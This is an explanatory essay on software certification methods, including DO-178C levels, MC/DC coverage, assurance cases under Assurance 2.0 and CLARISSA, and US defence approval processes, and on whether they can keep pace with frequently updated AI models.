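# Rapid software certification, and whether formal and automated methods can keep pace with fielded AI systems

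## What software certification is and what it rests on

Software certification is an accountable authority's decision that the risk of running a software system is acceptable for a stated use. An aviation regulator makes this decision for airliner software, and a senior official makes it for a payroll system at a US federal agency. The decision often takes a year or more, but many systems that contain AI now change every few weeks or months, so people are looking for faster ways to certify software.

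DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, set up a programme called Automated Rapid Certification Of Software. DARPA's *ARCOS* gives two reasons why certification is slow. First, human evaluators read the evidence, and there can be so much of it that their reviews are superficial, incomplete or very late. Second, nobody has a principled way to reuse a finished evaluation, so a component that appears in ten systems is evaluated ten times.

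Assurance evidence is whatever developers offer in support of the certification decision, including test results, analyses, proofs, reviews and records of who changed what. Varadarajan, Bloomfield and colleagues insist in *CLARISSA*, a 2023 paper on assurance tools, that evidence must support a claim, because otherwise it is only data. A log of ten thousand passed tests shows little until somebody writes down what the tests were for and why passing them matters.

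An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim about a system, through sub-claims, to the evidence. Engineers call it a safety case when the claim is about safety. Holloway and Graydon (2018), in *Explicate ’78*, a NASA study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), count the assumptions as part of the case too. In their example, developers argue that they have eliminated every hazard they identified. This supports a claim of safety only if they identified every credible hazard, which they have assumed. A reviewer who can name a credible hazard missing from the list has found a defeater, a specific reason why a claim or a step in the case may be wrong.

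### Verification and validation

Verification checks whether software meets its specification, the precise statement of what it must and must not do, while validation checks whether the specification is right. If the specification for an infusion pump calls for 50 millilitres an hour when the patient needs 5, a program that delivers exactly 50 passes verification but gives the patient ten times the required amount.

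Automation helps mainly with verification. A computer can check a program against a written specification as often as needed, but the specification must reflect what people want and how the world will behave, which are much harder to represent in a computer.

DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, deals almost entirely with verification. Holloway and Graydon reconstructed the standard's implicit argument and found that its conclusion about safety rests on premises about correctness alone. They accept this step for aviation, on the assumption that a separate safety process has already put everything needed for safety into the requirements. Developers who follow DO-178C faithfully may still produce a correct implementation of bad requirements. They add that the standard alone would work poorly in communities where programmers write their own requirements, as probably happens in much of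 AI development.

### Three forms of approval

The FAA and its European counterpart approve aircraft software mainly through DO-178C, which a joint American and European committee completed in 2011 as the latest in a series that began in 1982. It is a process standard, which lists objectives that developers must meet while they plan, write, test and control the software. The number of objectives depends on the software's level, which is based on the worst effect a failure could have on the aircraft. Umer (2025), in *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, cites flight control software as a typical example of Level A, the highest, because its failure could kill people and destroy the aircraft.

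| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code coverage that tests must reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Statement and decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | 0 | None |

Moving from Level B to Level A adds only two objectives. The larger change is in independence, the rule that the person who checks an item can't be the person who made it. Holloway and Graydon found that the differences between the two levels' objectives all concern confidence in the software's correctness. The software's required properties are the same at both levels.

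The regulator approves a particular version of the software for a described job on an aircraft. Developers can choose how they work. Umer compared two aerospace projects, one that ran in short cycles under the Scrum method and one that followed the traditional sequence from requirements to testing, and reported 76% less effort per requirement for the Scrum project, at Level A. That figure comes from a single pair of projects, so it may not apply to others. Umer also found that the Scrum team had extra verification to do because verification activities recurred in every cycle, and this finding seems more reliable.

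Aviation has a good safety record, but it is unclear how much of that record comes from the standards. Graydon and Holloway write in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* that there is little knowledge of whether standards for safety-critical software work, or even of what "work" would mean. When they searched DO-178C and its supporting material for reasons why a given set of objectives is sufficient, they often found none. Members of the committee behind it had agreed that nearly all the objectives were necessary but disagreed about why. The lack of stated reasons causes few problems while the technology stays the same, but when it changes, people need those reasons to judge whether a new kind of evidence serves the same purpose as the old.

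In argument-based approval, the developer writes an assurance case, which argues for a claim about the particular system, and the regulator or an independent evaluator judges whether the argument holds. The decision covers the case's top-level claim for a given application in a given environment. Varadarajan and colleagues prefer this to checking compliance with a standard. They say that under that approach developers can't see the rationale for the rules and regulators know too little about the design. In a report for the Californian research institute SRI, John Rushby argues that assurance cases can in principle fit a system more closely than general guidelines and adapt faster to new techniques.

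The price is that somebody has to judge an argument written for one system, and judges differ. DARPA already complains that evaluators' individual experience and biases make results inconsistent, and that is with written criteria to go by. (Varadarajan and colleagues' answer is a stricter way of building the argument, called Assurance 2.0.)

Security authorisation is a different sort of decision. A US government system needs an authority to operate (ATO) before it may run on government networks. *Security authorization to operate*, the official definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes a management decision by a senior official, who explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation on the basis of an agreed set of security and privacy controls. A companion NIST entry, *authorizing official*, makes this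 person formally responsible for operating the system at an acceptable level of risk. An ATO covers security and privacy, so a logistics program that orders the wrong quantities of fuel could still hold a sound one.

### MC/DC, a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise code

The most demanding entry in the table's last column is modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), a measure of how thoroughly tests exercise the code. Engineers first write tests from the requirements and run them, then measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. If some code was not exercised, a test or a requirement is missing, or the program contains a function that nobody asked for. Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues (2001), in *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, warn against writing tests from the code to fill the gap. Such tests can't reveal a requirement that the programmers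 forgot to implement, because there is no code for it.

The weakest measure, statement coverage, needs every statement to run at least once. Decision coverage needs every decision to come out both true and false. MC/DC goes further: for each condition inside a decision, the tests must show that this condition can change the outcome on its own. Take a program that acts only if "A and (B or C)" is true. Three conditions, each true or false, give eight combinations. Four tests are enough for MC/DC:

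| Test | A | B | C | A and (B or C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | true |
| 2 | false | true | false | false |
| 3 | true | false | false | false |
| 4 | true | false | true | true |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes, which shows that A affects it. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Tests 1 and 2 alone would satisfy decision coverage, but they would also pass if the programmer had written just "A" and left out B and C.

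For a decision with n inputs, MC/DC generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite a count of the logical expressions in five pieces of airborne equipment. About four in five of the expressions contained a single condition, but two contained 36 or more. At 100 tests a second, running all the combinations of 36 inputs would take nearly 22 years, while the minimum of 37 tests for MC/DC would take less than half a second.

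Running the tests is the cheap part of meeting the requirement for modified condition/decision coverage. *A Practical Approach to Modified Condition/Decision Coverage*, by Hayhurst and Veerhusen, reports an industry survey in which many developers found the requirement difficult and its cost exorbitant.

Even full MC/DC can miss errors. In the four tests above, B and C are never both true, so the tests would all pass if the programmer had mistakenly written "B or C, but not both". The measure still makes sense for conventional code, because the behaviour of such a program depends largely on its branches, and tests that exercise each condition in each branch exercise much of what the program can do.

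### Why full coverage means little for a neural network

A neural network's behaviour comes from its weights, which are stored numbers, rather than from decisions in its code. The code is a short loop. For each layer, it multiplies the incoming numbers by the weights, adds up the products, applies a simple function such as replacing negative values with zero, and passes the results to the next layer. It contains almost no decisions, and none like "A and (B or C)", so processing one photograph runs essentially every line. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, 2022) cites an earlier finding that a single random input reached 100% code coverage.

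If the same program is filled with random weights, it will recognise runway signs no better than chance, but its coverage will still be 100%. Dmitriev and colleagues therefore describe the coverage objectives as achievable for a network but unrepresentative. Developers can meet them and learn almost nothing about whether the network does something unintended.

DO-178C has a category for parameter files, such as configuration tables, that alter what a program does without altering its code. Developers could treat a neural network's weights as one of these files, but they would then have to verify all the behaviour that results from the weights. This kind of verification is practical for a small table, but Dmitriev and colleagues consider it impossible for a large network.

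### What else changes with a learned component

A learned component is a part of a system whose behaviour comes from training on data. People usually choose one because they can't write the rules down. For example, nobody can state in terms of pixels what makes an image contain a runway sign, so developers collect labelled examples, which largely take the place of a specification. Each example specifies only what the network should do with that one image, so validation depends in large part on whether the examples resemble the images the system will process in use.

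Learned models also lack a traceable link from requirements to code. DO-178C requires documented links, in both directions, between the requirements, the code that implements them and the tests that check them. In ordinary software, a reviewer can trace a line of code to the requirement it serves. Training sets a model's weights automatically, and no engineer can say which requirement a given weight serves. Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a learned model cannot meet the standard's traceability objectives.

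They did find a way to meet the standard at Level D. In their scheme, training happens before the software process begins, and the trained network is treated as a finished set of detailed ("low-level") requirements. The missing trace then falls within those requirements, to which no Level D objectives apply. This is a sound reading of the standard, but it works because Level D involves so little scrutiny of the software's internals, and it adds no evidence about what the network has learned.

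Level C is harder because it brings the detailed requirements into scope. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) reports an attempt to meet Level C with a network that recognises airport signs. Of the 23 objectives in the analysis, the developers met 14 directly. They covered another 4, which concern tests of the executable code, by testing the network model. They justified the remaining 5 through architectural mitigation, relying on the design of the surrounding system to contain the network's errors. Standards committees in Europe and the United States have meanwhile been working on aviation rules for machine learning.

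Retraining is the problem that matters most for speed. When a programmer edits one function of a conventional program, the trace shows which requirements and tests depend on it, so the team can often rerun just those tests and keep the rest of its evidence. Retraining can shift every weight at once, and may change the network's answers on inputs unrelated to the new data. The loop of multiplications stays the same, so neither the coverage figure nor the trace shows which old test results still hold. Dmitriev and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only networks that developers train beforehand and then freeze.

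Anyone who offers a faster route to certification should therefore be able to say how long it takes, what it establishes (and whether that is a fact about the specification, the code or the weights), what it leaves open, and what people must redo after a change. For a system that changes every few weeks, the last answer can matter more than the first. A month-long check is practical if its result remains valid through the next twenty updates, but if each retraining voids the result, the whole check must be repeated each time.

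## How often fielded AI systems change and how long approval takes

Published figures for approval times are scarce, and most come from people who want approval to go faster. GE (2022) said that recertifying modest code changes on critical military and industrial systems can take a year and cost $5 million. The company gave these figures in a press release about its $10.5 million project under DARPA's ARCOS programme, so it had an interest in making the existing process look bad. GE also said only that recertification can take this long, and the average may be well below a year.

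A single security authorisation (ATO) takes 12 to 18 months, according to a commentary in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine. The commentary estimates that accrediting a Pentagon-owned computing facility takes 6 to 18 months, or more than two years if the facility is classified or complex. It cites no source for these numbers and argues for more staff and funding, so these too are rough estimates from an interested party. According to PilieroMazza, a law firm that writes for defence contractors, the Defense Innovation Board also reported in January 2025 that the ATO process was slowing the release of critical software, and the Pentagon has since announced a Software Fast Track to speed it up.

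### How often the models change

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks into the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single measure of language model capability. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from its release in March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models took the lead in turn, holding it for a median of about seven weeks.

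That figure somewhat overstates how often a customer would need to switch. Epoch counts a model as the new leader if it raises the top score at all, even when the difference is within the margin of error. The lead also passes between companies, and a customer may stay with one of them. But Epoch's release dates show a similar pace within single companies. Excluding coding variants, OpenAI went from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 in four steps, averaging about 65 days each. Anthropic went from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.8 in three steps, averaging about 62 days each.

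Many AI systems don't change like this. The Pentagon has for years fielded models that do one task and stay fixed, and a year's wait for approval is tolerable for a component that will then be used for ten years. The mismatch between the pace of change and the time approval takes is worst for systems built on general-purpose models.

### Orders to go faster

The Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense, issued an AI strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, Secretary Pete Hegseth tells the department's Chief Digital and AI Office to agree with AI vendors on a delivery schedule that allows the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release. Buyers are to treat the ability to meet this schedule as a primary criterion when they choose future models. The order sets no date by which any particular system must switch to a newer model.

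Hegseth also lists ATOs, testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. He created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that don't come from an Act of Congress. The board therefore can't waive the operational testing that the law requires for major weapon programmes. It is less clear how much testing the law requires for a general-purpose model, and therefore how much the board could waive.

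Hegseth also wants faster reciprocity, a less drastic measure in the strategy, under which one office accepts an authorisation that another has already granted. This would address DARPA's complaint that evaluators repeat finished work, and it would remove only checks that somebody had already done. War on the Rocks calls reciprocity largely aspirational so far.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to fast adoption. The text supports much of that reading. It calls for the most advanced models to reach national security staff "without delay" and gives agencies 120 days to revise their procurement processes for this purpose. War on the Rocks says the memorandum also requires new models to be deployed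 within a month, but the public text contains no such deadline. The 30-day deadline comes from the January strategy.

Memorandum 11 also makes assurance one of four policy pillars and gives the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. It calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. War on the Rocks objects that no office is responsible for assurance and that the memorandum directs no funding to it. The first objection is a little unfair, since named officials must produce the methods and a joint assurance strategy, but the memorandum doesn't specify who will test each new model.

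Another clause conflicts with the demand for speed by barring any company from having the ability to "materially modify" an AI system that US forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This is a sensible protection against a vendor changing a model overnight, but it also means the government must approve every substantial update. The faster vendors improve their models, the more approvals it has to give.

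### Who is left to do the testing

The Pentagon has shrunk the office that independently checks whether its weapons work. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after combat failures of the M16 rifle and other scandals. Its staff approve test plans, confirm that test conditions were realistic, and report the results to the Secretary and Congress.

In his order of 27 May, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (Department of Defense, 2025), Hegseth limited the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. He allowed seven days for issuing dismissal notices and ending contractor support, and claimed the reorganization would save more than $300 million a year. Members of the House and Senate armed services committees complain in a letter (Office of Senator Warren, 2026) that the department has never produced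 the analysis behind the decision.

Estimates of the cut range from about half to about three quarters, depending on what is counted. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) gives 94 staff before the order, 82 of them civilians, so a limit of 45 cuts the staff by about half. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) cites government auditors, who counted 126 civilian posts, 20 of them vacant. Reducing those 126 posts to 30 is a 76% cut.

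Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that the number of weapon programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had stayed between 237 and 266 for the previous few years. The staff cuts don't explain the whole drop, because some programmes had finished testing, merged or been cancelled. The office decided that others no longer needed oversight. *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops*, an analysis by the watchdog group POGO, points out that the office dropped operational testing of the Army's new rifle, the XM7. That decision is hard to explain as routine, because the office's own latest annual report had given the rifle, with its computerised sight, a low probability of completing a 72-hour mission without a critical failure.

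The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, concluded in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the reorganisation streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Remaining staff took on more programmes than they could handle, some in fields they didn't know. GAO identified a risk that weapons will reach troops with undocumented faults but, as Military Times notes, didn't confirm a case of this happening.

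The test office doesn't grant ATOs, so these cuts don't directly change how long one takes. They matter for AI because a security authorisation doesn't establish that a model gives good answers, so someone else has to test that. War on the Rocks says the test office hasn't adapted its methods to general-purpose models that change every few months. It adds that the Pentagon's Responsible AI Office, which has taken on the work in practice, has also lost staff. That leaves the department relying on vendors' own benchmarks.

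### What delay costs, and what haste costs

"We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," Hegseth said in November 2025, in a speech that Military Times quotes. The argument is that soldiers who wait a year for a better tool spend that year fighting with a worse one, and some may die as a result. This is plausible, and regulators who count only the harm done by approved systems will miss the harm done by delay. But the January strategy asserts that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" without estimating the harm that delay causes.

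Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. That is close to the gap between Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, and Opus 4.8, released a year later. A department that always fields models a year late would therefore be using models that score about 14 points below the best available, although a higher score on general benchmarks needn't mean better performance at a particular military task.

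I find the security argument for speed in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) more convincing.

Twenty-one large organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. That is more than three and a half times the monthly record before Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find such flaws on its own. Once a flaw is public, attackers can use it against anyone who hasn't installed the fix. If the fix needs a full re-approval, the system stays exposed until that process is finished.

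One argument against rushing approval is the scale at which the military uses these models. According to War on the Rocks, US Central Command used Claude, through a targeting system called Maven, to generate and prioritise roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of a campaign. At that rate, an update that raised the share of wrong targets by one percentage point would add about ten wrong targets a day unless reviewers noticed them, and people tend to defer to fluent and precise recommendations. The commentary also argues that skipping tests can defeat its own purpose, because operators stop using a tool when nobody has worked out how it fails.

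Former defence officials quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* expect that cutting the test office could speed up fielding, at the risk of losing an independent check. But testing can also become faster without becoming less rigorous. In an earlier audit, GAO found that the Pentagon's test policies for most major weapon programmes largely omit practices such as involving testers early and testing in repeated short rounds. The letter from Warren's office says the department had acted on none of that audit's 13 recommendations by August 2026.

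### A worked example of the queue

Suppose a vendor releases a new version of a model every 2 months, starting in month 0, and each approval takes 12 months. The table compares an agency with enough teams to start reviewing every release the day it appears with one that has a single team, which starts on the newest release whenever it finishes a review.

| Month | Newest release | Approved release, parallel teams | Approved release, single team |
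|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 18 | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| 22 | 12 | 6 | 1 |
| 24 | 13 | 7 | 7 |

With parallel teams, the approved version is always six releases behind. This requires six teams, and each approved version is used for only 2 months before the next replaces it. At GE's price of $5 million a review, which may not apply to this kind of system, the reviews would cost $30 million a year. The single team costs less but reviews only one release in six (1, 7, 13 and so on). Its approved version starts six releases behind and falls to eleven behind before the next approval.

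If approval takes T months and a new release comes every R months, reviewing every release in parallel requires T/R teams and leaves the approved version T/R releases behind. More reviewers can examine a larger share of releases, but the newest approved version will still be T months old. To reduce its age, the agency has to reduce T. With a 30-day approval, T/R falls to about one half, and one team could review every release.

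### Three ways to shorten the wait

An agency can speed up certification by shortening each review, reducing what reviewers must recheck after a change, or allowing some changes without a separate review. Methods differ in which of these they offer, and each method works only under a certain condition.

| Method | What it mainly offers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evidence and arguments | Shorter review | Software can gather and check much of the evidence |
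| Continuous authorisation | No separate review of each update | The update goes through the process that the official approved |
| Automated testing and fuzzing | Shorter review | A program can recognise a wrong result |
| Formal proof of conventional code | Less to review again | The specification still holds, and a computer can recheck the proof |
| Neural-network verification | Shorter review | People can state the required property, and the tool can handle the network |
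| Statistical testing | Less to review again, in some cases | Results from the old version still count for the new one |
| Runtime monitors | Less to review again | The monitor and the limits it enforces stay the same |
| Changes approved in advance | No new review at the time of the change | The change stays within the approved plan |

A waiver from the Barrier Removal Board also lets a change go ahead without a review, but it doesn't replace the review with other evidence. Under continuous authorisation or a predetermined change plan, an official has at least examined the process or the limits beforehand.

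How much a shorter review would help depends on how the 12 months are spent, which GE does not break down. If reviewers spend most of the time reading evidence, automation could save much of it. If the file is mostly waiting for a busy official, better tools will make little difference until the agency hires more people or sends officials fewer changes to review.

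## Automating the evidence and the safety argument

In 2019, DARPA announced ARCOS, a programme to tackle slow human review and the repeated evaluation of the same components. DARPA also says certification requirements are often vague, so evaluators have to interpret them.

DARPA thought that software could take over much of the evaluators' work because the Pentagon wants its contractors to replace documents with design models, which programs can read, and engineers can now write assurance cases in machine-readable languages. ARCOS therefore funded tools to generate evidence, store it, and build and assess the argument. SRI, Honeywell and the University of Washington built DesCert ("Design for Certification") to generate evidence for new software. GE built RACK, a database that stores the evidence and records where each item came from. CLARISSA, which handles the argument, came from Honeywell,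 SRI, the University of Texas at Dallas and Adelard, a British firm that makes software for writing safety cases.

### One change, from code to argument

The teams tried their tools on ArduCopter, an open-source autopilot for drones. In *DesCert*, Shankar, Bhatt and colleagues (2022) worked on a fail-safe module that must react to events such as a low battery, the loss of GPS position, or the drone leaving its permitted area.

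Engineers write the module's requirements in CLEAR, a restricted form of English with fixed meanings. For a thermostat, they would write that if the heating is off when the temperature falls below the low threshold, the thermostat shall turn the heating on. One tool checks these requirements for conflicts and gaps and generates tests from them. A model checker explores the states a model can reach, looking for a case that breaks a wider rule, such as "the heater always comes on below the low threshold". The Checker Framework examines the code without running it and catches common mistakes such as using a missing value (a "null"). If programmers label their variables, it also catches mix-ups between quantities that a compiler treats as the same, such as ground speed and air speed.

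Suppose an engineer edits the code that records flight data, and one of its variables can now be null. Varadarajan (2024), in *Property-Driven Continuous Assurance of Software Designs*, sets out the whole chain as a short program. Applied to this edit, the program would:

1. run the analysis tools on the requirements, architecture and code, where the Checker Framework finds that the "no nulls" property no longer holds;
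2. bundle the results with their provenance and send them to RACK;
3. get back from RACK a list of what has changed since the last run;
4. use the list to update the links between the assurance case and its evidence;
5. search the list for violated properties and insert a defeater into the case for the failed null check.

Null values are among the vulnerabilities in the project's catalogue, and the security argument claims that for each exploitable vulnerability, some satisfied property protects against it. The defeater undermines this claim, so CLARISSA marks it and every claim that depends on it, up to the top of the case, as unsupported. It doesn't mark them as false, because a failed argument doesn't disprove its conclusion. The engineers can repair the code, refute the defeater if it is a false alarm, or accept it as a residual doubt if they judge it insignificant.

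A reviewer can then start with the broken claims instead of rereading the whole file, which is the kind of saving DARPA wanted. The program as printed calls every analysis tool on each run, so it saves reading time but not computing time. That is worthwhile if human review is the slowest step, but Varadarajan gives no timings.

### How Assurance 2.0 builds an argument

CLARISSA follows Assurance 2.0, a strict method for writing assurance cases that Robin Bloomfield of Adelard and John Rushby of SRI developed. In many assurance cases, the sub-claims only make the claim above them likely. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby want the sub-claims to guarantee that claim, because a gap in the reasoning may hide a safety flaw. They also want the finished case to be "indefeasible", meaning that no credible new information would change the decision.

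Authors build the argument from five kinds of step:

| Step | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Replaces a vague claim with a precise one | "The software is correct" becomes "the software satisfies DO-178C" |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with a similar one about another object or property | A claim about test coverage supports a claim that no code is unreachable |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim about the whole into claims about its parts | Each subsystem has the property, so the system has it |
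| Calculation | Computes one value from others | Average retrieval time follows from how often data is in the cache and how long a miss takes |
| Evidence incorporation | Connects a claim to evidence | Test records show that engineers reached the required coverage |

A step can also have a side-claim, which states the condition under which the step works. If an author splits "the system is safe" into one sub-claim for each hazard, the side-claim is that the sub-claims cover every hazard, alone and in combination. This was the unstated assumption in Holloway and Graydon's example. In Assurance 2.0 it gets its own box in the diagram, where a reviewer can challenge it.

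Authors must also distinguish what the evidence measures from what they want to conclude. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes on planes that had returned from combat and found more on the fuselage than on the engines. The count left out planes that had been shot down, so it didn't show that the fuselage most needed armour. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armour where there were no holes, because planes hit there had not come back. Similarly, code coverage of a neural network is an accurate measurement, but it doesn't support the claim that people want to make.

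Much of a typical case repeats arguments from earlier cases. In Assurance 2.0, authors can write such an argument once, as a template called a theory, and have experts certify it in advance. Varadarajan and colleagues compare a theory to a function, which programmers define once and call many times. Their ArduCopter case uses four theories, including a general argument that a tool T can guarantee, by static analysis, that code C has property P. To apply it, they filled in the Checker Framework as the tool and attached the evidence that the template requires. The software can also add a theory's standard defeaters, which authors must then answer.

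An evaluator reviewing a case that uses a certified theory needs to check only that the theory fits the system and that the required evidence is present. This would remove much of the repetition that DARPA complains about. It doesn't fully solve the problem of combining evaluations, because theories that are sound separately may conflict when used in the same case. In 2023 Varadarajan and colleagues were still working on rules to detect such conflicts.

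Software can check much of the finished argument. CLARISSA translates claims into a logic program and can search it for contradictions and missing evidence, such as test results without a coverage report. But people must still judge whether each step is convincing.

The method is also of limited use for learned components. Bloomfield and Rushby, who write mainly about conventional systems such as flight control, say that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how a system works. Nobody understands a large neural network that well.

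### Weighing a piece of evidence

Assessors can be very confident in a claim without having learned much from the evidence, because they may have been almost as confident beforehand. Assurance 2.0 therefore uses confirmation measures, which estimate how much the evidence itself contributes. CLARISSA relies mainly on two, named after John Maynard Keynes and the wartime codebreaker I. J. Good. For a claim C and evidence E:

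Keynes(C, E) = log [ P(C | E) / P(C) ]

Good(C, E) = log [ P(E | C) / P(E | not C) ]

Keynes's measure compares confidence in the claim after seeing the evidence with confidence before. If an assessor's confidence rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the ratio is 1.8 and its base-10 logarithm is 0.26, which Bloomfield and Rushby call "rather lukewarm". Good's measure compares how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false.

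*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) uses invented numbers to show why this matters. Its starting assumptions imply about 98.5% confidence that a program is correct before anyone tests it. Passing the tests raises that to 99.5%, a gain of only about one percentage point, so Keynes's measure is only about 0.004. A correct program would pass 98.5% of the time and an incorrect one 33% of the time, so a pass only triples the odds that the program is correct, and Good's measure is about 0.47.

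The tests in this example are weak mainly because the test oracle, the means of deciding whether an output is right, is unreliable. If the assessors first require strong evidence that the specification is testable, an incorrect program's chance of passing falls to 13%.

The measures also help in deciding what evidence to collect next. After a thousand passed tests, another pass is predictable and adds little. A clean static analysis result is less predictable, so it usually adds more.

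### Adding up the doubt

Assessors may also want a figure for the whole case. CLARISSA's original rule was the "sum of doubts", where doubt is one minus confidence:

doubt(parent) ≤ doubt(side-claim) + doubt(sub-claim 1) + … + doubt(sub-claim n)

If a step in the argument has four sub-claims held at 0.99 confidence and a side-claim held at 0.98, the doubts add up to 4 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.06, so confidence in the parent claim is at least 0.94. This bound holds however the errors are related, because the chance that at least one claim is wrong can't exceed the sum of their separate chances. Multiplying the confidences, which assumes that the claims are independent, gives 0.941, only about 0.001 higher.

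Adding up the doubt at every step greatly lowers confidence in a large safety case. The doubt in the top claim is the sum of the doubts in all the leaves, the lowest claims in the case. With 200 leaves held at 0.999 confidence each, the total doubt is 0.2, which leaves only 0.8 confidence that the system is safe. To reduce the doubt to 0.01, assessors would need 0.99995 confidence in every leaf, and nobody can judge a code review that finely. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) describes this method as relatively pessimistic and suggests it for small arguments in which confidence is already high.

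Under this rule, deleting evidence also lowers the calculated doubt. If the developers delete a branch with 50 of the 200 leaves, the doubt falls from 0.2 to 0.15. In 2024 Bloomfield and Rushby replied that, unless the branch was redundant, deleting it leaves a gap in the reasoning above it, which somebody must repair. They are right, but a person has to notice the gap, because the calculated doubt falls anyway.

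In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby stopped recommending the rule for general use. They now choose a formula based on why the sub-claims support the parent claim. The table applies their formulas to three sub-claims held at 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8.

| Relationship between the sub-claims | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown (sum of doubts) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
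| All needed, and independent | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Each covers a separate share of the risk (50%, 30% and 20%) | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Each covers only ground that the strongest already covers | The largest of the three | 0.9 |
| Independent checks of the same claim | 1 − (0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2) | 0.997 |

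(In the third row, 0.89 and 0.95 are the confidences in the later sub-claims, given that the earlier ones are true.)

When the sub-claims divide up the risk, the new formulas avoid the problem with large cases. If each of the 200 leaves covered a separate share of the risk, the result would be 0.999 instead of 0.8. But the choice of formula now matters more than the judgements that go into it, since the same three figures give anywhere from 0.3% to 45% doubt. An evaluator who distrusts a result should first ask why the developers chose that formula.

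The most generous formula, in the last row, assumes independence, which is hard to establish. Bloomfield and Rushby note that two checks, each with a confidence of 0.49, would give a combined 0.74 if they were independent, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 0.49 to 0.98. They use such calculations to compare arguments and decide where more evidence is worth gathering, and in 2024 they stressed that the absolute values mean little. A figure of 0.997 at the top of a case is therefore not a measured probability that the system is safe.

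### Confirmation bias

Critics object that assurance cases invite confirmation bias. Developers start with the conclusion they want, that the system is safe, and look for evidence to support it. After years of work on the system, they may not look very hard for evidence against it.

The designers of Assurance 2.0 reply that developers must search for defeaters, investigate each one and record the outcome. Developers can also argue the opposite case, and *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends using counterclaims and counter-cases to do so. In the fullest version, developers start from the claim "the system is unsafe" and try to refute every reason for believing it. Good's measure also helps a little, because to calculate it, assessors must estimate how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false.

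This is a sensible reply, but Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the practice of raising and managing defeaters needs further evaluation. The standard for doing this well has also shifted. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, ties confidence to the number and severity of the defeaters that developers have dealt with, which could encourage them to add easy ones. By 2023, Varadarajan and colleagues were saying that the quality of defeaters matters rather than their quantity.

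In the ArduCopter case, most of the defeaters concerned inadequate justifications or a lack of further evidence. A careful reader could find many such flaws without knowing much about how drones crash. Another weakness is that CLARISSA treats every reasoning step as sound until somebody attaches a defeater, so a step nobody has examined can look the same as one that reviewers examined and accepted. Defeaters let people record doubts, but the tool still depends on reviewers with the knowledge and motive to raise them.

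### Regenerating the case after each change

Researchers have recently tried to keep the safety argument up to date as the system changes. In *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025) built a plugin for the Eclipse programming environment and applied it to a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot visits four points in a fixed order, slows down if radiation passes one threshold, and stops if it passes a higher one.

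The developers write a file listing the properties they want the robot to have. Each time they save it, the plugin runs PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, and reads the results. It then writes a new argument, with one sub-claim for each property and a link to the result that supports it. The robot example has 17 properties, including the probability that the mission succeeds and a guarantee that the robot stands still in emergency mode.

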